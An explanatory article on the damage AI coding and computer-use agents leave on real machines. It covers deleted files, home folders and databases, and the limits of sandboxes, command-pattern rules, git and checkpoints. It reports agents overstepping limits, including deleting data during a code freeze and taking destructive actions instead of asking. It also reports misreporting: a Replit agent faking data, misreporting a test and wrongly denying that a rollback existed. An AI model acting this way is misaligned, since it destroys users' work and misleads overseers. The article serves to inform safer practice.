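# Damaged and inconsistent system state left by AI coding and computer-use agents

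## How agents change a computer, and what a damaged state is

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model carries out a software task largely by itself. The model reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, takes in the results and continues until it finishes or something stops it. Computer-use agents work similarly, but through a screen or web browser, clicking and typing in ordinary software. Well-known coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor, and Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor.

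Coding and computer-use agents work on real machines, and the effects of their mistakes remain after the session ends. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's production database (the live data a service depends on). That same month, a user of Gemini CLI reported that it had destroyed files it was only supposed to move. Other damage is harder to notice, such as a half-finished edit, a test server that is still running, or a setting that nobody changed back. System state means everything an agent's task can change, including files, databases, installed software, running processes, and the records that outside services hold.

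### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's Codex acts on that text. A program around the model, the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a reply to the user or requests a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs it on the machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message.

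The model's only information about the machine is therefore the text that comes back. The Unix command `rm`, which deletes files, normally prints nothing when it succeeds, whether it removed one temporary file or a year of work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) documents OpenDev, an open-source agent whose harness cuts command output at 30,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end. When a long session outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version.

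The closing message is also text. A message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", one of Bolin's examples, ends the turn whether or not the file exists. Some harnesses add a check. OpenDev, for example, looks for unfinished items on the agent's own task list before it lets the agent finish. But a run can also end because the agent has reached its limit on error recoveries or iterations, or because the user interrupts it. The loop has no step that undoes the agent's changes, so any made by then remain.

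### File tools and shell commands

An agent reaches the user's files in two ways, according to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code. The first is a set of built-in tools that run inside the harness and read, search and edit files. The second is the shell, the program that takes commands typed in a terminal window and starts other programs.

The harness's developers wrote the built-in tools, so they can put checks inside them. OpenDev's editing tool will not change a file if someone has modified it since the agent last read it, or if the passage to replace occurs more than once. It also saves the old content first so that the user can undo the edit. A separate tool creates new files but will not overwrite existing ones because, according to Bui, agents commonly do damage by rewriting a whole file from memory.

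None of this applies to a program that the agent starts from the shell. That program runs with the user's privileges, so the agent can empty the home folder, install software, alter a database or shut down a rented server if the user can. Developers cannot simply remove the shell, because building and testing software requires running arbitrary programs, and some recent designs give the agent only a shell.

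Harnesses compare the text of each command with a list of patterns and then allow it, block it or ask the user. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six harnesses and found that the number of default rules ranged from none in Cursor to about 150 in Claude Code. They object that a pattern matches only a command's wording, which reveals little about its effect. A rule against `rm` does not stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that removes the same file. An approval prompt that shows only `python3 setup.py` has the same weakness, because the user is approving whatever the script contains.

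Zhong and colleagues also write that policies on the built-in tools do not apply to shell commands at all. That is no longer entirely true of Claude Code. Anthropic documents that a rule denying access to a file also covers common shell commands that name it, such as `cat` and `sed`, and redirections, where the shell writes a command's output into a file. Anthropic acknowledges that the rule does not stop a Python or Node script that opens the file itself, and recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files a process can touch, however the agent words the command. But a sandbox has to leave the workspace (the project folder assigned to the agent) writable so that the agent can work, which leaves the project exposed. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, only Codex and Cursor switch a sandbox on by default, and both can offer to rerun a failed command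 outside it.

Whether an agent changes a file with a built-in tool or a shell command also affects whether the harness can undo the change. The harness can copy a file before a built-in tool edits it because it has the file's name, but before a shell command it has only a line of text, which may not name every file the command will change. Bui gives the example of `npm install`, which adds software packages to a JavaScript project and may also rewrite `package-lock.json`. A log of the agent's file-tool edits does not record that rewrite. With Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a user can reverse a change that the agent made with the editing tool, but generally not the same change made with `sed -i`, a shell command that edits a file in place.

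### Four kinds of damage

The damage that agents leave behind falls into four kinds, which often occur together:

- Lost data. Content that existed before the task is gone: a command cuts a source file down to zero bytes.
- A partial edit. The agent made some of the changes that belong together and left out the rest: it renames a function in four files and stops before the fifth, which still calls the old name.
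- An unreverted change. A leftover process, package, setting or test file outlives its purpose: a web server started for a test still occupies its port the next day.
- An inconsistent state. Parts of the system contradict each other: the code queries a database column that no longer exists.

One kind of damaged state can lead to another. For example, the owner of a small online shop might ask an agent to split the column `name` in the customer table into `first_name` and `last_name`. The agent has to add two columns, copy the data across, drop the old column, and then change the six source files that read it. If it stops after dropping the column, it leaves a partial state, in which only some steps of the change have happened. The state is also inconsistent because the shop's code still reads the dropped column, so every page that greets a customer by name fails. If the agent also copied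 three-part names incorrectly, the owner has lost data too and may not notice for weeks.

A partial state can still be consistent. Two new columns that nothing uses yet do no harm to the shop, which is why careful programmers add the new structure first and remove the old one last. An agent can also complete every step it planned and still leave an inconsistent state, for example by missing a monthly billing script in another folder that reads the old column.

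### How ordinary software avoids half-finished changes

Programmers had to deal with half-finished changes long before agents existed. For example, a bank transfer subtracts money from one account and adds it to another, and the money must not be lost if the system crashes between the two steps.

Databases prevent half-finished changes with transactions. The *Transactions* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, defines a transaction as a bundle of steps that forms "a single, all-or-nothing operation". If a failure prevents the transaction from completing, none of its steps affect the database, and the intermediate states are never visible to other transactions running at the same time. In SQL, the language for such databases, the programmer writes `BEGIN` before the steps and `COMMIT` after them. Without those words, each statement is its own transaction, as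 a database course at Aalto University points out. Each statement still succeeds or fails as a whole, but if a series fails partway, the earlier statements remain in effect.

Files have a weaker form of this protection. A program can write the new content to a temporary file and then rename that file over the old one. On Unix-like systems the rename either happens completely or not at all, so nobody finds the file half-written. OpenDev saves its own session records this way. But the guarantee covers only one file. Changing the shop's six source files takes six renames, and a crash after the third leaves three files with their old content.

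Another safeguard is idempotence, which helps when a program can't tell whether a step has already happened. Jena, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes idempotent operations as those that can run many times without changing the result beyond the first run. Setting a price to ten euros is idempotent, but raising it by one euro is not, because each repeat adds another euro. According to MDN's reference entry *Idempotent*, a program can safely resend an idempotent request when it is unclear whether the first one reached the server. On the web, PUT requests, which store content at a given address, and DELETE requests are idempotent by specification. POST requests, which are commonly used to place orders or start payments, are not guaranteed to be idempotent.

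Each command in a series of shell commands takes effect as soon as it runs. The shell has no database-style `COMMIT` to hold the effects back and no way to undo them. Joining commands with `&&` makes the shell stop at the first failure, but the changes already made remain. Joining them with semicolons is worse in this respect because the later commands still run after a failure, on a state that their writer did not foresee.

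The agent also cannot simply start again. In the shop, the command that adds `first_name` now fails because the column already exists. A command that appends a line to a settings file appends it a second time, and a script that inserts ten test customers leaves twenty. Many commands have a form that is safe to repeat, such as `mkdir -p`, which creates a folder and succeeds even if the folder already exists, but somebody has to choose it. The harness can also make it unclear how far a command got. OpenDev ends a foreground command after 60 seconds without activity, or after 600 seconds in total. Any files the command has already written stay on the disk, and the output may give the model little information about what was completed.

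An agent can use a transaction for the database part of the work. In PostgreSQL, it could add the columns, copy the names and drop the old column between one `BEGIN` and one `COMMIT`, so the customer table would never be left half-converted. But the transaction would not cover the six source files, the running web server or the billing script, and no ordinary mechanism ensures that a database and a folder of code either both change or both stay the same.

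### What git keeps

For the code itself, most programmers rely on git, a program that records a project's history. A commit is a snapshot of the project's tracked files, taken when the programmer chooses and stored in a hidden `.git` folder inside the project. Whether git can repair a damaged file depends on the file's status in git when the damage occurs.

Committed content is usually safe, because one command restores it if an agent deletes or garbles the file. Uncommitted changes are newer edits to a file that git already tracks. If the agent damages such a file, git can restore the last committed version, but the edits made since then are usually lost, and the restoring command itself overwrites them. An agent that runs `git checkout` to undo its own changes may therefore destroy an afternoon of the user's work in the same file. Git has no copy of untracked files, which nobody has yet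 added to it, and normally has none of ignored files, which the programmer has excluded by listing them in a file named `.gitignore`. Zhong and colleagues note that ignored files are often the sensitive or large ones, such as a file of passwords or a local database.

Git also cannot restore files outside the project, installed software or the rows of a production database. It keeps the project's history in `.git`, an ordinary folder, so an agent that can delete the project can delete the history too. The commits then survive only if the programmer has copied them to another machine.

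### Checkpoints and backups

Git records only what a programmer commits, and agents change files much faster than people commit them. Harnesses partly make up for this by saving checkpoints during a session. A checkpoint is a copy of some of the state that the user can return to. Returning to a checkpoint and discarding later changes is called a rollback. Claude Code makes a checkpoint at every user prompt and, by default, deletes the saved files about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. Anthropic says the feature is meant for quick recovery within a session and tells users to keep using version control for permanent history.

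A backup is a copy that someone makes on a schedule unrelated to any agent's work and keeps apart from the live data. The separation matters more than the schedule, because a copy on the same disk, or one that the same password can delete, may be lost along with the live data. A backup is also usually older than a checkpoint. If the shop copies its database at two in the morning and an agent ruins the customer table at five in the afternoon, restoring the copy recovers the table but loses fifteen hours of orders.

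Rolling back to a checkpoint can break a working system if the checkpoint doesn't cover everything the agent changed. Suppose the agent in the shop dropped the database column `name` with a shell command, then updated the six source files with its editing tool. The shop still works, but the owner dislikes the result and rolls back to the checkpoint. This restores the old files but not the database, which the checkpoint never covered, so the code now queries a column that no longer exists.

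## Lost files: failed commands, wrong paths and forgotten instructions

Agents have lost users' files by running commands that both agents and programmers routinely use to move, rename, delete and reset files. Files disappear when a command acts on something other than what the agent assumed, for instance because an earlier step failed or the shell interpreted a path differently. Deleting from the command line also bypasses the Recycle Bin on Windows and the Trash on a Mac, so the user cannot restore the files from there.

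Nearly all the evidence comes from the people who lost the files. Some of them published the commands, but others have little more than the agent's own explanation, which is much weaker evidence.

### A failed step taken for a success

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was comparing Google's Gemini CLI with Claude Code on a Windows computer. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts that he asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder. The agent replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

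The agent ran `mkdir` to create the folder and treated the step as done. It then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which tells the computer to move every file in the current folder to "anuraag_xyz project", one level up. Gupta could not find the new folder afterwards. When he asked the agent to reverse the move, it could not find the files either. In its last message, the agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had lost his data.

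Gupta's explanation relies on the fact that the Windows `move` command treats a destination that does not exist as a new file name. Suppose a folder holds `notes.txt`, `budget.xlsx` and `logo.png`, and an agent wants to move all three into a folder called `project`, which it wrongly believes it has created.

1. `move notes.txt ..\project` finds no such folder, so it moves the notes up one level and names the file `project`.
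2. `move budget.xlsx ..\project` puts the spreadsheet in place of that file. The notes are gone.
3. `move logo.png ..\project` replaces the spreadsheet with the image.

Only one of the three files survives, under the wrong name and without the extension that tells Windows how to open it. Windows would prompt for confirmation before the second and third commands overwrote a file if someone typed them by hand, but not when they run from a script. The Unix command `mv` overwrites without a prompt in either case. Adding a slash to the end of the destination prevents the accident on both systems, because the command then fails unless the destination is an existing folder.

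It is doubtful that this happened to Gupta's files. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and that AI had helped him with the analysis. Readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News questioned that analysis. The agent had used a single command with an asterisk to move all the files, and one reader wrote that Windows refuses such a command when the destination is missing, with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another claimed that Windows creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that if Gupta's account were right, one file called `anuraag_xyz project` should have remained, but the output he published shows none. Someone else wondered whether `mkdir` had failed because the new folder lay outside the agent's sandbox.

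Gupta also filed the case as issue 4586 in Gemini CLI's public bug tracker and attached what the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* calls a purported record of the full PowerShell conversation. Together, the record and the objections suggest that the files left the folder, but nobody has established where they went. The same evidence suggests that the agent went on without checking whether the new folder existed, which a single directory listing would have shown.

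The agent's apology does not establish what happened. A model asked to explain an earlier command has no separate memory of its reasons, so it writes a plausible account from the text of the session. One commenter in the thread on frontpage thought that asking could still be useful, because the model can read the full text of the session, which some harnesses do not show to the user. Another suggested inventing a session and asking the model why it took the steps in it, and said the model would give reasons for things it never did. At best, the explanation points the user to something they can check. In Gupta's case, the word "likely" marks the `mkdir` failure as a guess.

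A later case on a Mac shows more clearly how moving files can overwrite them. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking the agent to rename about 883 photos and leave about 250 others in the same folder alone. The agent wrote a loop to copy the number from each old name into the new one. The loop read the number from `BASH_REMATCH`, a variable that the bash shell fills in when it matches a pattern, but the Mac was running a different shell, zsh, where the variable stayed empty. The photos therefore all got the same new name instead of numbered names like `new_0001.jpg`, and each `mv` replaced the photo before it. Only one of the renamed photos remained, a file of about 50 KB. The 250 others were untouched.

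The user looked for a Time Machine backup and for local snapshots, which are macOS's saved copies of a disk's earlier state, and found no snapshots. A Cursor staff member, who did not dispute the account, thought recovery software might still work and put the odds at "medium". Renaming a file on the same disk changes only its directory entry, so the contents of the overwritten photos could still be on the disk in space marked as free. Saving anything else to that disk would lower the odds of recovery. The staff member also recommended that in future the agent print all the `mv` commands without running them, to check that no two destinations are the same, which in this case would have shown that all 883 files had the same destination.

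A file can also lose its contents without being moved. *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a post by _Z11 on Google's developer forum, reports that an agent in Antigravity, Google's coding platform, tried to rewrite many source files with one Python command and left dozens of them empty. The user says the agent should have read each file completely before opening it for writing. Python empties an existing file as soon as a program opens it in the ordinary writing mode, so a program that reads the file after that gets nothing and saves nothing back. The user also reports that Antigravity's Undo button did not restore the contents. The person who replied on the forum could not reproduce the problem and asked for details, so the user's diagnosis is unconfirmed.

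### A path that means something else

Before running a command, a shell replaces certain symbols and names in it with what they stand for, and the program receives only the result. A small difference in what the agent writes can therefore change the target completely. In the commands below, `-r` and `/s` include everything inside a folder, while `-f` and `/q` skip confirmation prompts.

| Command | What it deletes |
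|---|---|
| `rm -rf ./~` | a folder named `~` inside the current folder |
| `rm -rf ~` | the user's home folder |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | the folder whose path the variable `HOME` contains, normally the home folder |
| `rmdir /s /q cache` | on Windows, the folder `cache` inside the current folder |
| `rmdir /s /q \` | on Windows, whatever the user may delete on the current drive |

In July 2026, several users of OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol reported losing files. The best-known of them, the AI investor Matt Shumer, lost most of his home folder, which is where a computer keeps nearly all of a user's documents, photos and settings, and usually their code. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, on July 10, the day after the model's release, Shumer was using it for a cleanup task in Codex's Ultra mode, which gives the agent a high degree of autonomy. A sub-agent, a helper that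 the main agent starts for part of the work, reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which began deleting his home folder. Shumer noticed and stopped the command, but most of his files were already gone.

OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of Codex deleting users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said this mostly happened when users had turned on full access mode and Codex ran without its sandbox and without auto review, a check meant to catch risky actions (Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to change the `HOME` variable to point to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home folder in "an honest mistake".

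Developers sometimes have a legitimate reason to change `HOME`. Many programs store settings in the folder it names, so a developer can test a program without touching the real settings by pointing `HOME` at an empty temporary folder, running the test and then deleting the folder. Deleting it with `rm -rf "$HOME"` is safe only if `HOME` still points to the temporary folder. If the agent sets the variable in one shell and the harness runs the next command in a new one, `HOME` has its original value again and the command deletes the user's files. Sottiaux's statement does not give this much detail, so the mistake may have happened differently in Shumer's case.

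The files are lost when the model deletes the folder that the variable names. Some press accounts were unclear about this. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* at first says the model clears the variable, which by itself would delete no files.

OpenAI's explanation is stronger evidence than an agent's apology because the company investigated the reports before it answered. But OpenAI is describing its own product, and Sottiaux said only what happens "most commonly", so some deletions may have had another cause. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI calls such deletions extremely rare but says they should not happen even in unprotected mode. The article also points to OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, which had already described the model looking for a way around an obstacle and taking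 a destructive action instead of asking. OpenAI found that instructions to be especially persistent made this worse.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes the planned remedies: a change to the model's standing instructions, a push towards safer permission modes, more safeguards in the harness, and a detailed post-mortem. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes a safeguard that arrived on July 16. Codex's command-line version has a detector that blocks certain destructive commands whatever the user's approval settings, and that day's release extended it to more forms of forced `rm`. Vaughan's examples of blocked commands are `rm -rf /`, `rm -rf $HOME` and `rm -rf ~`. The command that reportedly ran on Shumer's Mac spelled out the path instead, so a rule that looks for the text `$HOME` would not have matched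 it. In August, Renascence's brief *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had patched the fault, which the brief described as a cleanup routine for temporary folders that ran against real files.

Claude Code users have lost home folders too. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series by Docker, whose products isolate programs from the rest of a machine, retells an issue that a Claude Code user filed in November 2025. The agent had mistakenly created a folder named `~`, and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced `~` with the path of the home folder, so `rm` ran on the home folder instead. Putting the `~` in quotation marks or writing `./~` would have prevented this. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a larger loss and attributes it to a "variable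 collision", meaning that two uses of the same variable name interfered with each other.

On Windows, major file losses usually come from a delete command whose path points to the top of a drive. In November 2025, Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, was using Google's Antigravity to build a program that sorts photos by rating. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which names the D: drive but no folder. In The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), Tassos says that he had been using Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. He accepted part of the blame and put the rest on Antigravity for allowing such a command. He could not recover the deleted files, but he had copies of most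 of them on another drive. Google did not dispute the report and told The Register that it was investigating.

In July 2026, a user posted a similar report on Google's developer forum, titled *CRITICAL BUG*. The user had been downloading scientific journals with Antigravity for months. After a minor download error, the user told the agent to stop, delete the working folders from that session and start again. The agent's next command affected the C: drive, where Windows is installed. The computer froze, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

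The evidence for what the agent ran is thinner than in Tassos's case. The command in the post, `rmdir /s /q \`, comes from the agent's own message. It fits the damage, since a lone backslash means the top of the current drive, but the user did not publish a log and asked Google to examine its records. The user's account also changes during the thread. The user first wrote that nobody could recover decades of personal files, and later that the vast majority had synced to the cloud and been restored. The first message also says that the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Another forum member objected that Antigravity asks before it runs terminal commands unless the user has automated approval. The user replied that the tool asks so often, and is right so often, that people get used to clicking "approve". That is a fair criticism of approval prompts, but it does not show whether this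 user approved the fatal command. Even if the user did, a person skimming the prompt would have had to notice that a folder name was missing after the backslash.

The reports about the Codex app for Windows contain even less evidence of what went wrong. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) includes a March 7, 2026 report from an Australian user who was running GPT-5.4 with full access. The project folder suddenly appeared empty, and files had also vanished from the desktop and other projects. The user writes that no command or warning came first. In the same source, a student reports asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in the project folder. The student noticed a problem only when "permission denied" errors appeared for some files in AppData, the folder where Windows programs keep a user's settings and data. By then about 700 GB had been lost, possibly including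 college work, and the student was waiting for an external drive to store any files that recovery software could find. Wrong paths are the obvious suspicion in both cases, but neither account identifies the command that deleted the files.

### Uncommitted work and hard resets

Git protects committed work from most of these accidents, but agents also tidy up with Git commands that discard uncommitted work. The most drastic is `git reset --hard`, which returns every tracked file to its state in a chosen commit. It discards all uncommitted edits to those files, including the user's, without a confirmation prompt.

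Suppose an agent accidentally includes two unrelated files in a commit while the user has uncommitted edits in a third file, `report.py`. If the agent then runs `git reset --hard HEAD~1` to go back to the previous commit, it removes the latest commit from the project's visible history and erases the user's edits to `report.py`. A user who knows where to look can still recover the commit, because git keeps abandoned commits for a while, but git can't restore the edits because they were never committed. Running `git reset HEAD~1`, without `--hard`, would also have undone the commit but left the files unchanged.

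One programmer described a similar case in the thread on frontpage in July 2025. He had told Claude to fix a commit that contained unrelated files, and it ran the same hard reset. He was experienced enough to find the abandoned commit. Another commenter caught Claude trying to hard-reset a project without first checking whether all the uncommitted changes were its own. Running `git status` would have listed them. These are short anecdotes without logs, but the commands they name have well-known effects, so they depend less on interpretation than Gupta's case does.

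Other commenters in the thread had asked Claude to remove one function or one test from a file and saw it delete the whole file. This was a nuisance for people who had committed beforehand. One user posted an excerpt from a session in which the agent deleted the main source file, wrote that it had made a mistake, and ran the undo command of jj, a version-control program that can work on git projects. The user thought this was the wrong command, but it worked because his standing instructions made the agent commit after every terminal command, so the state before the deletion was only one step back.

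### Instructions that drop out of the session

In the cases so far, the agent ran a command that had an unintended effect. An agent can also delete exactly what it intended to, after the instruction not to delete it has disappeared from its prompt.

An agent can lose an instruction in a long session when the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may keep the task but leave out a condition. For example, "Go through my inbox and find what can go, but don't delete anything until I say so" can become "The user wants to clear out the inbox." After that, the model's prompt no longer contains the condition.

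Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a loss on X in February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and link to their accounts. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by her account the instruction was lost in the process. The agent started deleting emails and did not stop when she messaged it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer to end it. Her explanation is plausible because it matches how compaction works, but confirming it would require seeing the summary that the model received.

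An agent can also destroy a file by trying to recreate it from incomplete context. A GitHub Copilot user in the thread on frontpage watched the agent garble a file with a badly formatted edit. The agent then said it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but the part of the conversation that still fit in the prompt no longer contained enough of the original. Copilot's undo function restored the file. Rereading a file before replacing it avoids some of these losses, but it would not have helped here because the file on disk was already damaged.

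A forgotten instruction is easy to confuse with one that the agent still had in its prompt but did not follow. One Claude user in the same thread had given the agent a to-do list on which the item about database queries was already ticked off. The agent deleted the existing files in the relevant folder and wrote new ones. When the user asked why, it replied that it had thought it was supposed to do the task. Nothing suggests that the ticked item had dropped out of the agent's context. The user who wrote the Antigravity post about the C: drive also accused the agent of ignoring the earlier conversation, but the agent blamed the syntax of the command, and the post contains no evidence that the agent had lost context.

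### Documents and photos

People now use agents for ordinary office work as well as code, and those who use them for office work are less likely to have git or a habit of committing. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent, in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked it to organize his wife's desktop. According to Docker, he gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent used terminal commands to delete a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. A user can overlook missing photos for a long time, whereas a missing source file usually causes the next build of the program to fail.

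In November 2026, an agent deleted lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor. It reported the deletion, and he recovered the notes through Dropbox, a service that copies a folder to the cloud and to the user's other devices.

A syncing service differs from the separate copy that Tassos M had on his second drive because it copies deletions as well as edits. A file that an agent removes from the laptop soon disappears from the synced folder on every other device. However, many services keep deleted files and older versions for a limited time, and the Cursor staff member who answered the owner of the 883 photos mentioned 30 days. Within that period a user can restore files that an agent deleted or overwrote, provided they were in the synced folder and someone has noticed the loss.

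## Deleted databases: Replit in July 2025 and the cases since

A business's database changes all day, and many people use it at once. If an agent deletes it, customers may notice within minutes.

The two best-documented database deletions happened on Replit in July 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. In both cases, the company that provided the database confirmed the deletion. For most of the lost files, the only evidence is the user's report and the agent's apology.

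### Nine days on Replit

Replit is an online service where people build apps by describing them to an agent and then publish them. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, used it in July 2025 to build an app for SaaStr's community of people who run software businesses. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack (2025).

Lemkin enjoyed using Replit at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On July 12 he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. On July 17 he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, although three and a half days on his latest project had cost him $607.70 on top of a $25 monthly subscription.

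The next day he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code. In a video he also described a database of 4,000 records about people who did not exist. Invented records can hide other damage because a page that should show an error or an empty list shows plausible names instead, so the person testing the app has no reason to look for missing data.

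Lemkin had also told the agent to stop making changes. Software teams can enforce a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the code, by withdrawing permissions so that the system refuses any change. Lemkin could only write the freeze into the chat, which left the agent's tools working as before.

According to SaaStr, he gave eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The Register takes the same number from his video, where he gives it after the story of the invented people, so some of the warnings may not have been about the freeze.

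On July 18 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. Fortune reported that the agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been building on Replit for about nine days. That mistake is a good reason not to rely on the agent's account of its motives.

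The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so it is hard for others to work out what led to the deletion. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development, and he called this unacceptable.

The Stack also doubts that the word "production" fits what it considers a quickly made pet project. Replit did not separate development from production, because an app used the same database before and after its owner published it.

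### One database for testing and for live use

SaaStr describes the shared database as the biggest problem. Lemkin had never thought that the published app and the version he was still working on would use the same one.

An app connects to its database using a connection string, a line of text that contains the database's address and usually a user name and password. Suppose an agent is testing a sign-up form. It creates twenty fake users, checks that the form works, then empties the table of users to clean up. This is harmless if the connection string leads to a test database, but if the app has only one database, the cleanup also deletes the real users.

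Lemkin's agent worked on the production database by default because there was no other. It needed write permission for its ordinary work, and that permission also allowed it to delete everything in the database. An instruction in the chat could make a deletion less likely but could not prevent it.

### The rollback that the agent ruled out

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. On July 19 Lemkin posted that the agent had been wrong and that the rollback had worked.

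Some press accounts describe the recovery differently. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a deletion "without warning or rollback". Lemkin's own post, which is the better source, describes a successful recovery, as does SaaStr's later account. Neither gives the number of records restored.

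Replit's quick-start guide at the time, as quoted by The Stack, already described what Lemkin needed, a rollback that also reversed database changes. The feature was about two months old. Replit introduced it in the release notes *May 16, 2025* (2025) as "time travel" through a project's history, without mentioning databases. Five days later, Soto (2025) explained the database part in *Replit App History*, on the blog of Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases.

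Neon kept a history of all changes to a database, typically for up to seven days, and could open the database as it had been at any moment in that period. It calls such a reopened version a branch. Creating one is quick because Neon doesn't copy the whole database. The branch shares its existing data with the original and stores separately only what changes afterwards, a technique called copy-on-write. A rollback on Replit used it as follows:

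1. Replit asked Neon for a branch from the exact time of the checkpoint.
2. It loaded the git commit for that checkpoint, together with the agent's memory from the same moment.
3. It put the branch in the place of the current database.

The rollback therefore returned the code and the data to the same point, but it also discarded any good data added since the checkpoint. With a single database, the lost data could include records from the live app.

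SaaStr attributes the agent's false answer to its lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. Soto's article suggests that the answer was plausible because, before App History, Replit rolled back code with git, which does not restore a database. The answer would have been true of that older feature and is still true of many other coding tools. Nobody has shown that the agent got it from either source.

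The agent's answer could have led Lemkin to lose his data. A user who believed it and began rebuilding the records by hand might have discovered the rollback only after Neon's seven-day restore window had closed. Lemkin told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the answer.

Jason Lemkin went back to work on July 19, but the rollback had not changed what the agent could do. On July 20 he tried another code freeze and reported that the agent broke it almost immediately. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

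### What Replit has changed

Masad announced that Replit's staff had worked over the weekend and started to separate development and production databases automatically, with staging environments to follow. For users who wanted a code freeze, he promised a planning or chat-only mode that would let them discuss a project with the agent without risk to the code. He also said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. Fortune lists improvements to the rollback system among the updates. According to SaaStr, the agent would also get access to Replit's documentation so that it could suggest a rollback when something went wrong.

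Replit released the separate databases in beta that same month, starting with new apps, and planned to extend them to all users. The planning mode came later. On October 1, 2025, *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* (Sawers, 2025) described it as recently introduced.

Replit's current documentation describes an arrangement that would have prevented Lemkin's loss if it works as described:

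| | July 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Databases for a published app | one, for testing and live use | one for development and one for production |
| Agent's access to live data | could read, change and delete it | can read a copy but not change the original |
| What a rollback to a checkpoint restores | the code and the only database | the code and the development database |
| How the user restores live data | with the same rollback | with a separate restore, to any second in the past seven days by default |

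The agent reads live data through a read replica, an up-to-date, read-only copy. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by adding or removing columns, and these changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could delete data and lets the user test the app on a converted copy of production, then applies the changes only if the user approves them.

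A careless approval can therefore still destroy live data. Suppose the agent renames the column `phone` to `mobile` in the development database. The publishing tool prompts the user to confirm the rename. If the user does not, the tool deletes `phone` from the live database, along with the phone numbers in it.

Replit's promise covers the production database that Replit manages. An app can also use an outside database through a connection string that the user has stored in the project's settings, and the agent can check those settings. The user has to limit what that connection string allows.

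The separation has also made it harder to restore a whole app. Replit warns that rolling back to a checkpoint never changes production data and that restoring production data does not change the code. To return both to the same moment, the user has to restore the production database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. A user who restores only the database may end up with code and data that do not match.

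After a production restore, the user can go back further but not forward, so someone who picks a time an hour too early cannot use the same tool to recover that hour. Users can shorten the seven-day restore window to as little as six hours, or turn it off, to reduce storage costs. Those on the more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days, and most paying users can add a daily backup that does not depend on the window.

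Older apps took longer to become safe. Under the previous system, copying an app also copied its connection string, so the original and the copy used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

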